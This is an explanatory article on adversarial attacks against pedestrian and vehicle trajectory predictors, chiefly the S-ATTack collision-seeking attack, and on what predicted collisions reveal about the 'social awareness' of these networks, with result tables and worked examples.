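# Adversarial attacks on trajectory prediction: do the models learn social awareness and collision avoidance?

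## What does a trajectory predictor do, and what would count as social awareness?

A trajectory predictor takes the recent positions of road users and outputs their likely positions over the next few seconds. Self-driving cars and delivery robots use these forecasts to plan their movements. Most current predictors are neural networks trained on recordings of real pedestrians and traffic. Their designers often call them socially aware, meaning the forecast for one person takes account of the people nearby. Adversarial attacks test this description. A researcher slightly alters the observed path of one road user, runs the predictor again and examines how the forecast fails. What a failure shows about social awareness depends on the predictor's task and on what the researcher counts as a failure.

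### From perception to planning

*Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (Yadav and Meisen, 2026) describes the usual software of a self-driving car as a sequence of perception, prediction and planning. Perception turns sensor readings into a list of objects with positions. Prediction forecasts where those objects will go. The planner then picks a path for the ego vehicle, which is the self-driving car itself. The stages are not always divided this way. *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2022) classifies prediction as part of perception in the driving platforms Baidu Apollo and Autoware.

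A bad forecast leads to a bad plan. Konstantinidis, Dallari Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *From Marginal to Joint Predictions*, give the example of a forecast in which two other vehicles cross an intersection at the same moment and collide. An ego vehicle that plans around this forecast may brake too hard, drive too cautiously or carry out an unsafe plan.

Newer "end-to-end" systems are trained as a whole, from sensor input to driving, but many still forecast what other road users will do. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a survey by Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), treats UniAD as the turning point because it kept detection, tracking and prediction as learned stages and organised them all around the final plan. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) likewise describes a single "World Decoder" that predicts the behaviour of other road users and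 generates trajectories for the car.

### The task in symbols

Suppose a scene has N road users. Let Xⁱ be the list of road user i's H observed positions, each a pair of ground coordinates, and let X be all N lists. The predictor is a function f that returns Y = f(X), the predicted next T positions of every road user. Let Z be their actual next T positions in the recording. Many predictors also accept velocity, heading or a lane map.

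*Joint Metrics Matter* (Weng, Hoshino and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard setting for pedestrians as H = 8 and T = 12 at 2.5 positions per second, or 3.2 seconds of past and 4.8 seconds of future. Vehicle data have more positions per second. Argoverse 2, a collection of 250,000 driving scenes that Konstantinidis and colleagues used, has ten, with five seconds of past and six of future.

The most common measure of quality is the average displacement error (ADE), the distance between forecast and recorded position, averaged over the horizon:

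ADE = (1/T) Σₜ ‖Yₜ − Zₜ‖

The final displacement error (FDE) is the same distance at the last step alone.

A pedestrian at a kerb may cross or turn, and three seconds of past movement are often not enough to tell which. Many predictors therefore output K different forecasts, commonly 20 for pedestrians and 6 on Argoverse 2, and researchers score only the one closest to the recorded path. This best-of-K error is a lenient measure. Kothari, Kreiss and Alahi (2020), in *Human Trajectory Forecasting in Crowds*, point out that a model could do well on it with 20 evenly spread paths that ignore the input, and they recommend K = 3.

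With several road users in the scene there are two ways to pick the best forecast. Write e(i, k) for the ADE of the k-th forecast for road user i. Then

marginal error = (1/N) Σᵢ minₖ e(i, k)

joint error = minₖ (1/N) Σᵢ e(i, k)

The marginal error is calculated from the best path for each road user, even if those paths come from different forecasts, while the joint error uses a single forecast for the whole scene. Suppose two friends, Ann and Ben, walk side by side and K = 2. One forecast is exact for Ann and 2 metres off for Ben, and the other is the reverse. The marginal error is zero, although neither forecast keeps the friends together. The joint error is 1 metre. The gap is large in practice. On the ETH/UCY recordings of pedestrians, the predictor MemoNet had the lowest marginal ADE in Weng and colleagues' comparison, at 0.22 metres, but its joint ADE was 0.43 metres.

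Predictors can also be marginal or joint. Marginal prediction forecasts each road user separately, while joint prediction forecasts several together so that their futures are consistent. Joint prediction seems better suited to social awareness, but Yadav and Meisen object that joint models assume idealised cooperation, which makes them unreliable when somebody does not cooperate. A low joint error also does not guarantee few collisions. In the comparison by Konstantinidis and colleagues, the model with the lowest joint ADE (0.84 metres) had a collision rate of 0.0153, while a model with a slightly higher error (0.90 metres) had a lower rate of 0.0085.

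### Avoidance by rule and avoidance from data

Before neural networks, modellers wrote avoidance in by hand. The classic example is the social force model of Helbing and Molnár, in *Social force model for pedestrian dynamics*, which treats a walker as if forces acted on them. The forces stand for motives; nothing physically pushes the walker. The total is a sum:

F = (v₀e − v)/τ + repulsion from other people + repulsion from walls + attraction to friends or sights

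In the first term, v is the walker's current velocity, v₀ their desired speed, e the direction of their goal, and τ the time they take to return to the desired velocity, which was half a second in the simulations. Repulsion comes from a potential that decays exponentially with a distance b, on a scale of 0.3 metres. The potential is stretched along the neighbour's direction of travel because people leave each other room for the next step. Anything outside the walker's 200-degree field of view has half the effect. Simulated crowds following these rules formed lanes and took turns at a narrow door, as real crowds do.

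A learned predictor contains no such repulsion term. It has an interaction module, a part of the network that gathers information about the neighbours and passes it to the part that produces the forecast. Kothari and colleagues sort the designs by how they gather it:

- Pooling on a grid lays a square grid around the person and fills each cell with information about whoever stands there. Social LSTM, the 2016 network that began this line of work, fills it with the network's internal summary of the neighbour's past. The directional pooling of Kothari and colleagues uses the neighbour's relative velocity instead.
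- Attention gives each neighbour a weight, usually a learned one, and adds up their information accordingly.
- Graph networks treat people as nodes and their interactions as edges. Kothari and colleagues show that a common type amounts to attention under another description.

All of these let the network represent avoidance, but none requires it to avoid anyone. Training rewards predictions close to the recorded path, and as Kothari and colleagues note, the network has to learn collision avoidance implicitly, from recordings in which people avoid each other.

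A predictor's design can also limit its ability to avoid collisions. *Social NCE* (2020) notes that Social-STGCNN and Trajectron++ use the neighbours' positions only up to the end of the observed period. Later steps of the forecast therefore cannot respond to where the neighbours have moved since, and collision rates at long horizons are known to be high. Such collisions may result more from outdated positions than from a failure to learn how people behave.

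### Three things called a collision

Studies of social awareness usually report a predicted collision rate, the share of cases in which a forecast path comes closer than a set threshold to another path. This rate means little unless the reader knows which other path the forecast was compared with.

A collision metric can compare a person's predicted path with either the neighbour's predicted path or the path the neighbour took in the recording. Kothari and colleagues call the first Col-I, which tests whether the predicted future is consistent with itself, and the second Col-II. A high Col-II doesn't necessarily mean that the predictor lacks social awareness. Two people who meet head-on could both pass on the left or both on the right. If the predictor picks left when they went right, its forecast is socially plausible, but the predicted path may still run through the neighbour's recorded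 one.

The table gives some of Kothari and colleagues' results on real scenes where pedestrians interact. The Kalman filter extrapolates each person's motion and ignores everyone else.

| Predictor | ADE / FDE (metres) | Forecast against forecast (Col-I) | Forecast against recorded path (Col-II) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalman filter | 0.87 / 1.69 | 16.2% | 22.1% |
| Social force | 0.89 / 1.53 | 0.0% | 13.1% |
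| Neural network without interaction module | 0.60 / 1.30 | 13.6% | 14.8% |
| Social pooling | 0.53 / 1.14 | 6.7% | 13.5% |
| Directional pooling | 0.56 / 1.22 | 5.4% | 13.0% |
| Attention over neighbours' summaries | 0.56 / 1.22 | 7.2% | 14.8% |

The interaction modules roughly halve the number of collisions between forecasts but barely change the number of collisions with recorded paths. The social force model's forecasts never collide with each other, as expected from its rules and calibration, but its average error is slightly worse than the Kalman filter's.

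An open-loop test scores forecasts against recorded data. In a closed-loop test, the car acts on its forecasts as the simulation runs, and "collision" has another meaning, an overlap between simulated vehicles. Yadav and Meisen argue that the usual displacement errors fail to penalise collisions. They trained a predictor partly on its own simulated driving and cut closed-loop collisions by up to 27% on nuScenes, a driving dataset, and by up to 79.5% at busy intersections in another, DeepScenario. However, the surrounding vehicles in their test replayed recorded paths, so they could not brake to avoid a collision.

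Collision thresholds also differ. *SafeCritic* (2019) counts a collision when two positions are within 0.10 metres of each other, and Weng and colleagues use 0.2 metres, both well under the width of a person's shoulders.

### Why avoidance became the proxy

Saadatnejad, Bahari and colleagues (2021), in *Are socially-aware trajectory prediction models really socially-aware?*, give the usual reason for testing social awareness with collisions. People interact in many ways, but avoiding collisions is a key behaviour that they rarely fail at, and earlier designers had already offered it as evidence that their models were social. Collisions are also easy to measure, since this takes only two paths and a distance threshold. *Social LSTM with Dynamic Occupancy Modeling for Realistic Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction* (2025) still presents the collision rate among forecasts as a measure of learned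 avoidance.

Pedestrians rarely collide in the recordings, though the rate is higher in dense scenes. On the ETH/UCY data, Weng and colleagues counted 0.5% of real pedestrians as colliding, compared with 6.3% in the forecasts of AgentFormer, the best earlier predictor on this measure. In the densest scene, the figure for real pedestrians was 2.1%. Some of these pedestrians were probably just walking together: *Predicting pedestrian trajectories at different densities* (2023) reports that, when real paths are replayed, a distance threshold sometimes counts people walking in a group as colliding. *SafeCritic* adds that people do sometimes bump into each other, so a good model should sometimes forecast collisions. The right target is therefore the recorded collision rate, which need not be zero.

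A more serious problem is that collision counts miss much social behaviour. Weng and colleagues classed 44% of the pedestrians in these data as walking in a group, and they show a predictor sending two companions off in different directions. That forecast is socially wrong, but it doesn't raise the collision rate because the paths don't cross. The same problem arises with merging and yielding. When a car joins a busy road, either it pushes in and the others slow down, or it waits and they keep their speed. A forecast in which the car waits and the others slow down anyway makes no sense, but it contains no collision. Even a predictor that forecast everyone standing still would score perfectly, provided nobody started out too close. A low collision rate is therefore weak evidence of social awareness, though a high rate is better evidence of a defect if it compares forecasts with forecasts and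 the predictor had the information it needed to avoid the overlap.

### Adversarial perturbations

The average collision rate is measured on ordinary inputs, while an adversarial attack searches for the worst input close to an ordinary one. In *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*, Yan and Yin (2025) describe the general form of an attack as adding a perturbation to the input, with its size kept below a limit ε, that is chosen to make the model's output wrong.

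For trajectories, the researcher picks one road user, the target agent, and changes its observed path from X¹ to X¹ + R, where the perturbation R contains a small shift for each observed step. Saadatnejad and colleagues limited each shift to 0.2 metres for pedestrians, about the average error of systems that locate people from camera images. Zhang and colleagues allowed shifts of up to 1 metre for vehicles, which keeps a 1.7-metre-wide car within a 3.7-metre lane if it was originally centred.

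The standard way to find R is projected gradient descent. The attacker runs the predictor on the altered path and computes a number L that expresses the aim, for instance the distance between two forecast paths, which the attacker wants to shrink. Calculus gives the gradient of L, which shows how L would change if each observed coordinate moved a little. The attacker moves every coordinate a small step α in the direction that lowers L, then cuts back any shift that exceeds ε:

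R ← Π(R − α∇L(R))

Here Π stands for the cutting back, or projection. The loop repeats, up to 100 times in both studies.

This is a white-box attack because it uses the model's gradients, whereas a black-box attack uses only the model's outputs. Zhang and colleagues built a black-box attack with particle swarm optimisation. It keeps ten candidate perturbations, queries the predictor with each and moves the candidates towards those that have worked best. Yan and Yin also describe transfer attacks, in which the attacker prepares the input using one model and tries it on another.

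Adversarial attacks come from image classification, where a wrong output is simply a different label. A trajectory predictor outputs coordinates, which shift a little with almost any change of input, so researchers have to decide how much shift, and in which direction, counts as a failure. Saadatnejad and colleagues chose a collision between two forecast trajectories. Zhang and colleagues chose displacement error and deviation to one side, and took half a lane width, about 1.85 metres, as the point where the ego vehicle's decisions are likely to change.

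The other, more fundamental change is that a small alteration to the input can change the correct output. Altering a few pixels doesn't turn a cat into a dog, but altering a few positions can change the correct forecast. At 2.5 positions per second, shifting the last observed position by 0.2 metres changes the walker's apparent speed over the last step by up to 0.5 metres per second, more than a third of the average walking speed of 1.34 metres per second that Helbing and Molnár assumed. A predictor should respond to that. *Robustness in trajectory prediction for autonomous vehicles* (Hagenus, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2024) defines robustness as consistent output when the observed past changes slightly, which is too strict for shifts of this size. Comparing the new forecast with Z doesn't show whether the forecast is right either, because Z is what followed the original past, and there is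 no record of what would have followed the altered one.

Checking whether forecasts collide partly avoids this difficulty. Saadatnejad and colleagues reason that people avoid each other in every scenario, so a forecast in which they collide is wrong whatever future the altered past implies. That holds as long as a person could have walked the altered path and it leaves the two people time and room to step aside.

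## Can a change of a few centimetres make a model predict a collision?

A change of a few centimetres is often enough to make a model predict a collision, at least for pedestrian predictors published between 2016 and 2020. Saadatnejad and colleagues showed this in 2021 with the socially-attended attack (S-ATTack), published in a journal in 2022. The six predictors they attacked forecast a collision in 7% to 16% of cases on unaltered input. After the researchers shifted one person's observed path by an average of 3 to 11 centimetres, the rate rose to between 59% and 90%. Part of this effect has little to do with social behaviour, since a forecast extends the last observed movement over almost five seconds and a small change at the start can become a large one by the end.

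### The condition for a successful attack

The attacker adds the perturbation R to the target agent's observed path and leaves everyone else's as it was. Let Ŷ stand for the forecasts that the predictor makes from the altered scene. The attack succeeds if both of these conditions hold:

‖Rₕ‖ ≤ ε for every observed step h

‖Ŷʲₜ − Ŷ¹ₜ‖ < γ for at least one neighbour j and one future step t

Saadatnejad and colleagues set the collision threshold γ to 0.2 metres, the same as the limit ε on each shift. A predicted collision therefore requires the forecasts for the target agent and a neighbour to come within that distance of each other at the same moment. The attack can change both forecasts, because the neighbour's may depend on the target agent's past.

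The distance matrix D(R) contains the distances between agent 1's forecast positions and those of its neighbours. It has a row for each neighbour and a column for each future step, with entries dⱼₜ = ‖Ŷʲₜ − Ŷ¹ₜ‖. The attack succeeds if any entry falls below 0.2 metres. Five neighbours and twelve future steps give 60 entries, and a more crowded scene gives the attacker more chances.

### Choosing whom to collide with

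Projected gradient descent lowers a single number L, so the attacker has to turn the whole matrix into one number. Saadatnejad and colleagues compared three ways of doing this. The simplest, which they call no attention, is

L = ‖D(R)‖_F

The Frobenius norm ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Lowering it pulls the target agent's forecast towards every neighbour at every future step. Neighbours on opposite sides pull it in opposite directions, and the researchers point out that a distant person is a poor candidate for a collision. Squaring the entries makes this worse because it gives distant neighbours more influence on the gradient. A neighbour ten metres away has ten times the influence of one a metre away.

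Hard attention concentrates on the closest meeting:

L = Σ wⱼₜdⱼₜ + λᵣ‖R‖_F

The weight wⱼₜ is 1 for the smallest entry of the matrix and 0 for all the others, so the sum equals the smallest distance. The other term, with λᵣ = 0.1, penalises large perturbations, which steers the search towards a collision that needs little change to the input. The weakness of this objective is that the closest meeting may not be the easiest to turn into a collision. A neural network can respond strongly to a shift in one direction and hardly at all to a shift in another, so a collision with someone further away may be easier to produce.

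Soft attention leaves the choice of meeting to the optimisation:

L = Σ wⱼₜ tanh(dⱼₜ) + λᵣ‖R‖_F − λ_w‖W‖_F, with every wⱼₜ ≥ 0 and Σ wⱼₜ = 1

W is the table of weights, which start out equal and which the attacker adjusts together with R. The function tanh rises almost in proportion to small distances and levels off at 1 for large ones. Its slope is 0.42 at one metre and 0.01 at three metres, so distant people hardly affect the search. The last term, with λ_w = 0.5, favours concentrated weights, because the norm of W is 1 when one entry holds all the weight and 0.13 when 60 entries share it equally. Near the end of the search, one neighbour at one future step has almost all the weight.

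### The algorithm

The attacker searches by projected gradient descent, starting with R at zero. In each round, the attacker runs the predictor on the altered scene, moves R a small step in the direction that lowers L, and cuts back any shift above the limit. The attacker also checks the distance matrix every round and stops as soon as an entry is below 0.2 metres.

Saadatnejad and colleagues' pseudo-code differs from this in two ways. It adds the gradient instead of subtracting it, which would push the forecasts apart, and it limits shifts only in the positive direction. These are probably mistakes in the write-up, because the text describes ordinary projected gradient descent. The text also applies the 0.2-metre limit to each coordinate separately, so a point could move 0.28 metres diagonally, slightly more than the formal condition allows.

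The search stops at the first collision, so the reported perturbation sizes show how much change was enough to cause one, but not how bad a forecast the full 20 centimetres could produce.

### Results on six pedestrian predictors

The six predictors cover the main ways of gathering information about neighbours. Four ran on Trajnet++, a benchmark with a common split of the ETH, UCY and WildTrack recordings, and received nine observed positions. The other two received eight. Social-STGCNN ran on its own prepared version of ETH and UCY, and PECNet ran on the Stanford Drone Dataset, which shows pedestrians from above. All six forecast twelve steps, and each pedestrian served in turn as the target agent.

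The collision rates in the table compare forecasts with forecasts, and the attack uses soft attention.

| Predictor | Information about neighbours | Data | Collision rate, no attack | Collision rate, attacked | Average shift per point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social-LSTM (2016) | Grid pooling | Trajnet++ | 7.8% | 89.8% | 3.1 cm |
| Social-Attention (2018) | Attention | Trajnet++ | 9.4% | 86.4% | 5.7 cm |
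| Social-GAN (2018) | Max-pooling | Trajnet++ | 13.9% | 85.0% | 3.4 cm |
| Directional pooling (2020) | Grid pooling of relative velocity | Trajnet++ | 7.3% | 88.0% | 4.2 cm |
| Social-STGCNN (2020) | Graph network | ETH/UCY | 16.3% | 59.1% | 11 cm |
| PECNet (2020) | Attention-based pooling | Stanford Drone | 15.0% | 64.9% | 7.1 cm |

The attack increased Social-STGCNN's collision rate the least, but even that rate more than tripled. The last two predictors look harder to attack, but they were tested on different data, so we can't tell from the table whether they are more robust. The table suggests that resisting this attack and avoiding collisions on ordinary inputs are separate abilities, because Social-STGCNN had the highest collision rate before the attack and the lowest under it.

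Saadatnejad and colleagues then compared the objectives on directional pooling, which had the lowest collision rate on unaltered inputs. They included random noise as a control.

| Change to the observed path | Collision rate | Average shift per point |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.3% | 0 |
| Random noise | 17.6% | 19.9 cm |
| No attention | 44.7% | 17.9 cm |
| Hard attention | 84.8% | 4.1 cm |
| Soft attention | 88.0% | 4.2 cm |

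The noise moved the points almost five times as far as soft attention did, yet it caused only a fifth as many collisions. The direction of the shifts therefore matters much more than their size. The 17.6% collision rate under noise is the more relevant figure for ordinary sensor errors, since they are not chosen to cause a collision. It is still more than double the rate on clean input.

Most of the attack's strength comes from targeting one meeting point. Moving from no attention to hard attention nearly doubled the collision rate and cut the average shift by more than three quarters. Soft attention raised the collision rate by only another 3.2 percentage points, but it can make a large difference in a single scene. In one illustrated scene, the attack failed without attention despite an average shift of 15.5 centimetres. It succeeded with hard attention at 4 centimetres, and with soft attention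 at only 1.4, because soft attention picked a meeting point that was further away but easier to reach. A shorter workshop paper by Saadatnejad and colleagues shows a scene in which an average shift of 0.9 centimetres made Social-LSTM predict a collision.

### Transfer between predictors

S-ATTack is a white-box attack that needs the predictor's gradients, which someone trying to mislead a real robot is unlikely to have. Saadatnejad and colleagues therefore also tested transfer attacks, using the four predictors that share the Trajnet++ data. The table gives the resulting collision rates, again between forecasts.

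| Predictor that received the altered path | Computed on Social-LSTM | Computed on Social-Attention | Computed on Social-GAN | Computed on directional pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social-LSTM | 89.8% | 82.7% | 85.1% | 68.3% |
| Social-Attention | 53.0% | 86.4% | 57.8% | 70.0% |
| Social-GAN | 40.8% | 59.7% | 85.0% | 84.1% |
| Directional pooling | 88.4% | 81.3% | 55.6% | 88.0% |

When an attacker computes perturbations on one predictor and applies them to another, the average collision rate is 69%, compared with 87% when the attacker uses the target predictor's own gradients. Perturbations computed on Social-LSTM worked slightly better on directional pooling than those computed on directional pooling, but they made Social-GAN forecast a collision in only 40.8% of cases. The collision rate for the social force model, which has built-in repulsion, stayed at about 1%.

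The researchers report only collision rates for the transferred perturbations, not their sizes. The one example they illustrate has an average shift of 15.1 centimetres, well above the 4.2-centimetre average in the main test. The results therefore don't show that a 4-centimetre change computed on one predictor usually makes another predict a collision.

They suggest that the same perturbations work on different networks because none of the networks has a built-in tendency to avoid collisions and there is too little training data to cover all the inputs that an attacker can reach. All four predictors were also trained on the same recordings, so they may have learned the same tendencies. This fits a remark in *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* (Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues, 2026) that attacks on vehicle predictors transfer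 remarkably well between models trained on similar datasets. The test does not show whether S-ATTack's perturbations would transfer to a predictor trained on other data.

### The last observed point

The predictors all rely heavily on the last observed position. When Saadatnejad and colleagues added random noise of less than 0.2 metres to one observed point at a time, noise on the last point changed the forecast most. The perturbations that S-ATTack finds are also largest at the end of the observed path.

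A predictor with no interaction module at all shows why this gives the attacker so much power. Schöller, Aravantinos and colleagues (2019), in *What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction*, tested a model that takes a pedestrian's last two positions and repeats the step between them. If p is the last position and q the one before it, the forecast for k steps ahead is

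p + k(p − q)

The following numbers are calculated for this model and do not come from any of the studies. Suppose the attacker moves p sideways by 3 centimetres. The starting point of the forecast moves by 3 centimetres, and each repeated step adds another 3. After k steps the forecast has moved by (k + 1) × 3 centimetres, which is 39 centimetres at the twelfth step. Two people whose forecasts would have ended 55 centimetres apart now end 16 centimetres apart, which S-ATTack counts as a collision.

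The attacker can move the endpoint further by also moving q 3 centimetres in the opposite direction. Each repeated step then changes by 6 centimetres, and the endpoint moves by 75 centimetres. With the full allowance of 20 centimetres per point, the endpoint moves by 5 metres.

A small change in the input can therefore have a large effect on the predictions of a model that has no information about other people. This explains how such a small attack can work, but it does not justify the predicted collision. A socially aware model could follow the new heading and still keep the two people apart by predicting that one of them slows down or curves away.

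Schöller and colleagues found that the neural networks of the time, though not pure extrapolators, had little advantage over a constant-velocity model. On ETH and UCY, that model had an average displacement error of 0.39 metres, against 0.44 and 0.45 for two neural predictors that also output a single path. Removing the older positions from a network's input did not make its forecasts worse. If the last step carries most of the useful information, training for low displacement error encourages the network to rely on it. Schöller and colleagues also argued that interactions between pedestrians are too complex for the networks to predict. That is too strong as a general claim, since Kothari and colleagues later found that interaction modules reduce errors in scenes chosen because pedestrians interact in them.

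S-ATTack's shifts are concentrated at the end of the path, so the last ones are larger than the average suggests. An average of 4.2 centimetres over nine points adds up to 38 centimetres. In the extreme case, an attacker could move the last two points by 19 centimetres each and leave the rest unchanged, though S-ATTack's perturbations need not be that uneven. A strict limit on every point is a better test of whether a few centimetres are enough. Saadatnejad and colleagues lowered the limit to 3 centimetres in their retraining experiment, and directional pooling still predicted a collision in 37.3% of cases before they retrained it.

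Extrapolation cannot explain every result. In one scene, the researchers altered the path of a third pedestrian, and the predictor forecast a collision between two others whose observed paths had not changed. A model that extrapolates each person separately could not do this, so the change must have passed through the interaction module. Such a module can help prevent predicted collisions, but it can also give an attacker another way to cause them. *AdvDO* (2022), a study of attacks on vehicle predictors, also reports that altering one vehicle's past can distort the forecasts for others. It adds that modelling motion and social features together, which helps on ordinary inputs, may make a predictor more vulnerable.

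### Collision-seeking attacks since 2021

The six predictors are now six to ten years old, and few researchers have repeated the experiment on newer ones. The closest later test, in *Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Robustness Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Models* (Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues, 2025), concerns cars. It used a "false positive collision attack", which tries to make a self-driving car expect a crash that will not happen. The test used 1,024 left turns that 16 people had driven in a simulator while an oncoming self-driving car went straight ahead. The attacker could move the observed positions of the turning car, the target agent, by up to 0.9 metres. The predictor was Trajectron++, a model from 2020.

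The attack easily moved the forecast but rarely moved it into the other car. The final displacement error grew from 0.28 to about 2.5 metres, while the predicted collision rate rose only from 1.5% to 2.0%. Limiting the attack to acceleration and steering that a car could manage left the rate about the same, at 2.0% to 2.1%. Some attacks that aimed only at a large displacement error also reached 2.1%, so aiming for a collision brought no clear benefit.

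These figures do not contradict the 88% for directional pooling, because the two tests measure different things:

- Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues compare the forecast for the turning car with the recorded path of the oncoming car. That path is fixed, whereas in S-ATTack the neighbour's forecast can move too.
- They have one possible collision partner and a horizon of 1.2 seconds. S-ATTack can use any neighbour within 4.8 seconds.
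- Their rate is the share of 100 forecasts per scene in which the outlines of the two cars overlap. A few colliding forecasts in a scene barely raise it.

They blame the weak result partly on the choice of a left turn, where a forecast that swings wide can miss the oncoming car. Their experiment at least shows that a large forecast error does not always lead to a predicted collision, even when the attacker is trying to cause one.

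In *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024), the attacker searches for changes that make the predicted path of another vehicle interfere as much as possible with the self-driving car's planned path.

For pedestrians, the best evidence on newer predictors is a mathematical bound rather than an attack, and it comes from the group behind S-ATTack. *Certified Human Trajectory Prediction* (Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues, 2024) studied directional pooling and two newer models, EqMotion and AutoBot. AutoBot learns a joint distribution over the paths of several people. The researchers ran each predictor on 100 noisy copies of an observed path and took the median forecast. For this "smoothed" predictor, they could calculate a region that the forecast cannot leave under any perturbation of up to 10 centimetres in total. The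 total is the square root of the sum of the squared displacements at all nine observed points, so it allows about 3.3 centimetres at every point or 10 centimetres at a single one.

A neighbour's recorded path entered that region in 49% of cases for directional pooling, 53% for AutoBot and 57% for EqMotion. Without smoothing or attack, the predictors had collision rates of 9.4%, 8.8% and 10.1% against the recorded paths. So in about half the cases, the calculation cannot rule out that a small perturbation causes a collision. A real attack might succeed much less often, because the region may include forecasts that no small perturbation can produce. The newer predictors had smaller displacement errors than directional pooling but no better guarantee against collisions.

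Bahari and colleagues also attacked EqMotion to change its forecast as much as possible. In the scene they illustrate, the forecast moved by more than 2 metres. EqMotion is therefore still sensitive to small changes in its input, but a shifted forecast does not necessarily include a collision.

Most recent attacks have a similar aim. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (*TrajRS*, 2026) attacked four pedestrian predictors, including AgentFormer, which forecasts everyone in a scene together. They counted a forecast as safe if the best of 20 paths stayed within 2 metres of the recorded one, regardless of where the neighbours were. Li, Yan and colleagues (*DTP-Attack*, 2026) tried to make vehicles appear to turn or change speed, or to increase the displacement error. Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues state in a footnote that they exclude models that predict all road users at once.

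As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published a collision-seeking attack on a joint pedestrian predictor. Such a test would be informative because S-ATTack works by breaking the consistency that joint prediction is meant to provide. So far, the rates of 59% to 90% apply only to the older models.

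## Does a predicted collision show that the model lacks social awareness?

A predicted collision shows a gap in what the model has learned about avoidance, but not that it has learned nothing. To get from S-ATTack's results to a verdict on social awareness takes an argument with three premises:

1. People rarely collide.
2. The altered scene is still an ordinary one, in which people could avoid each other.
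3. A model that had learned avoidance would therefore forecast no collision in it.

The evidence for the first premise is good, and the second mostly holds. The third is the weakest, because a model can avoid collisions in most scenes and still fail in the ones an attacker picks.

### How often recorded people collide

Kothari and colleagues give no collision rate for the recorded people in Trajnet++, the benchmark behind four of the six attacked predictors. The best figures come from ETH/UCY, which overlaps with Trajnet++. The 0.5% average that Weng and colleagues found there comes almost entirely from one crowded university scene. Two of the other four scenes have no collisions, and the remaining two have rates of 0.1% and 0.2%.

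Weng and colleagues also sorted pedestrians by behavior. In the table, "avoiding" means coming close to someone who is not walking in the same direction. AgentFormer made the forecasts from unaltered input, and the collision rates compare different pedestrians' forecasts with each other.

| Pedestrians | Collisions in the recording | Collisions in the forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Walking in a group | 1.0% | 10.3% |
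| Avoiding someone | 1.1% | 20.1% |
| Following or leading someone | 2.8% | 12.4% |

Among people who had someone to avoid, collisions were about 18 times as common in the forecasts as in the recording.

Other studies count collisions differently, so small differences between studies mean little. *SCAN* (2021) counts people within 0.10 metres of each other in each video frame and gets an average of 0.19%. Its highest rate is 0.73%, in the Zara2 scene, where Weng and colleagues found 0.2%.

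The distance threshold matters more. *Simulation of collision avoidance behavior in crowd movement by data-driven approach* (2026) models a body as an ellipse, 0.4 metres across the shoulders and 0.24 metres deep. Two such bodies always overlap if their centres are less than 0.24 metres apart, so they overlap in any forecast that meets S-ATTack's threshold of 0.2 metres. *Social LSTM with Dynamic Occupancy Modeling for Realistic Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction* uses circles with a radius of 0.2 metres, which doubles the threshold to 0.4 metres. *Predicting pedestrian trajectories at different densities* reports that, in dense crowds, raising the threshold from 0.2 to 0.4 metres nearly doubles the collision rate among forecasts and takes the rate in the recorded crowds from almost zero to a high level. *Human Trajectory Prediction via Neural Social Physics* (2022) sets the radius so that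 the recorded rate is close to zero. That is a sensible way to compare models, but the first premise is then true because of how the radius was chosen.

S-ATTack may miss some collisions because it compares positions only at the forecast steps, which are 0.4 seconds apart. If two people each walk towards the other at 1.34 metres per second, the gap between them closes by about 1.07 metres between steps. Their forecasts could pass through each other without the two people being within 0.2 metres of each other at any step.

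The first premise therefore holds, since the recorded collision rate at 0.2 metres is far below the rates under attack on any plausible way of counting. However, the comparison is complicated by people who walk together. In about a fifth of Trajnet++'s real test scenes, the main pedestrian walks beside someone at an average distance of a metre or less. An attacker has only a small gap to close in these scenes, and a forecast in which companions bump shoulders is less absurd than one in which people crash head-on. S-ATTack's published rates count both kinds of collision together.

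### Whether the altered scene leaves room

The second premise would fail if the perturbation put people on a course where nobody could avoid a collision. The social force model provides a check. Saadatnejad and colleagues gave it the altered paths that they had computed against the four Trajnet++ networks. It forecast no collisions from the original paths, and collisions in 0.6% to 1.3% of cases from the altered ones, depending on which network the perturbations came from. So in about 99% of the altered scenes, a simple model of walking forecasts a path on which the target agent avoids everyone.

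The researchers interpret this as robustness and attribute it to the model's explicit avoidance rule. But they never attacked the social force model directly, and an attacker who used its equations to choose the perturbations might do better. The result is stronger evidence for a different conclusion, that most of the scenes leave time and space to step aside. It doesn't settle whether anyone could have walked the altered past trajectories, which include sudden changes of speed.

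The social force model's forecasts are also less accurate than the networks'. Much of this difference is due to the particular model rather than to built-in avoidance. Kothari and colleagues also tested ORCA, a rule-based method that changes each walker's preferred velocity only as much as needed to avoid a collision for a set time. Its forecasts never collided either, and its average error was 0.68 metres, against 0.89 for the social force model. But in crowds of more than two people per square metre, ORCA's simulated walkers tend to freeze. *Predicting pedestrian trajectories at different densities* found that ORCA still had no collisions in such crowds but made very large errors over long horizons.

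### Collisions without an attacker

The six predictors forecast collisions even without an attack, in 7.3% to 16.3% of unaltered cases, well above any recorded rate at the same threshold. This suggests that S-ATTack does more than exploit a quirk in predictors that have otherwise learned avoidance well. More recent predictors do better. *Revisiting Numerical Forecasting Models for Language-Based Trajectory Prediction* (2026) lists rates between 2.2% and 3.0% for five of them on ETH/UCY. It follows the protocol of *Social NCE*, which for two predictors counted collisions only in the first four of the twelve forecast steps. If the newer figures have the same limit, the rates over all twelve steps could be higher.

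Saadatnejad and colleagues also put two pedestrians on courses that would bring them face to face at a chosen forecast step, added a little random noise to the observed positions, and ran the predictor. They repeated this 1,000 times for each step with Social-LSTM and directional pooling. Because the noise was random, the failures did not result from a search for damaging perturbations.

Both networks often predicted that the two people would walk into each other. In one illustrated encounter, Social-LSTM predicted a collision at the third forecast step, while the social force model slowed the walkers down early and avoided it. The researchers published the collision rates as a heat map without numbers, so it is hard to say how frequent the predicted collisions were.

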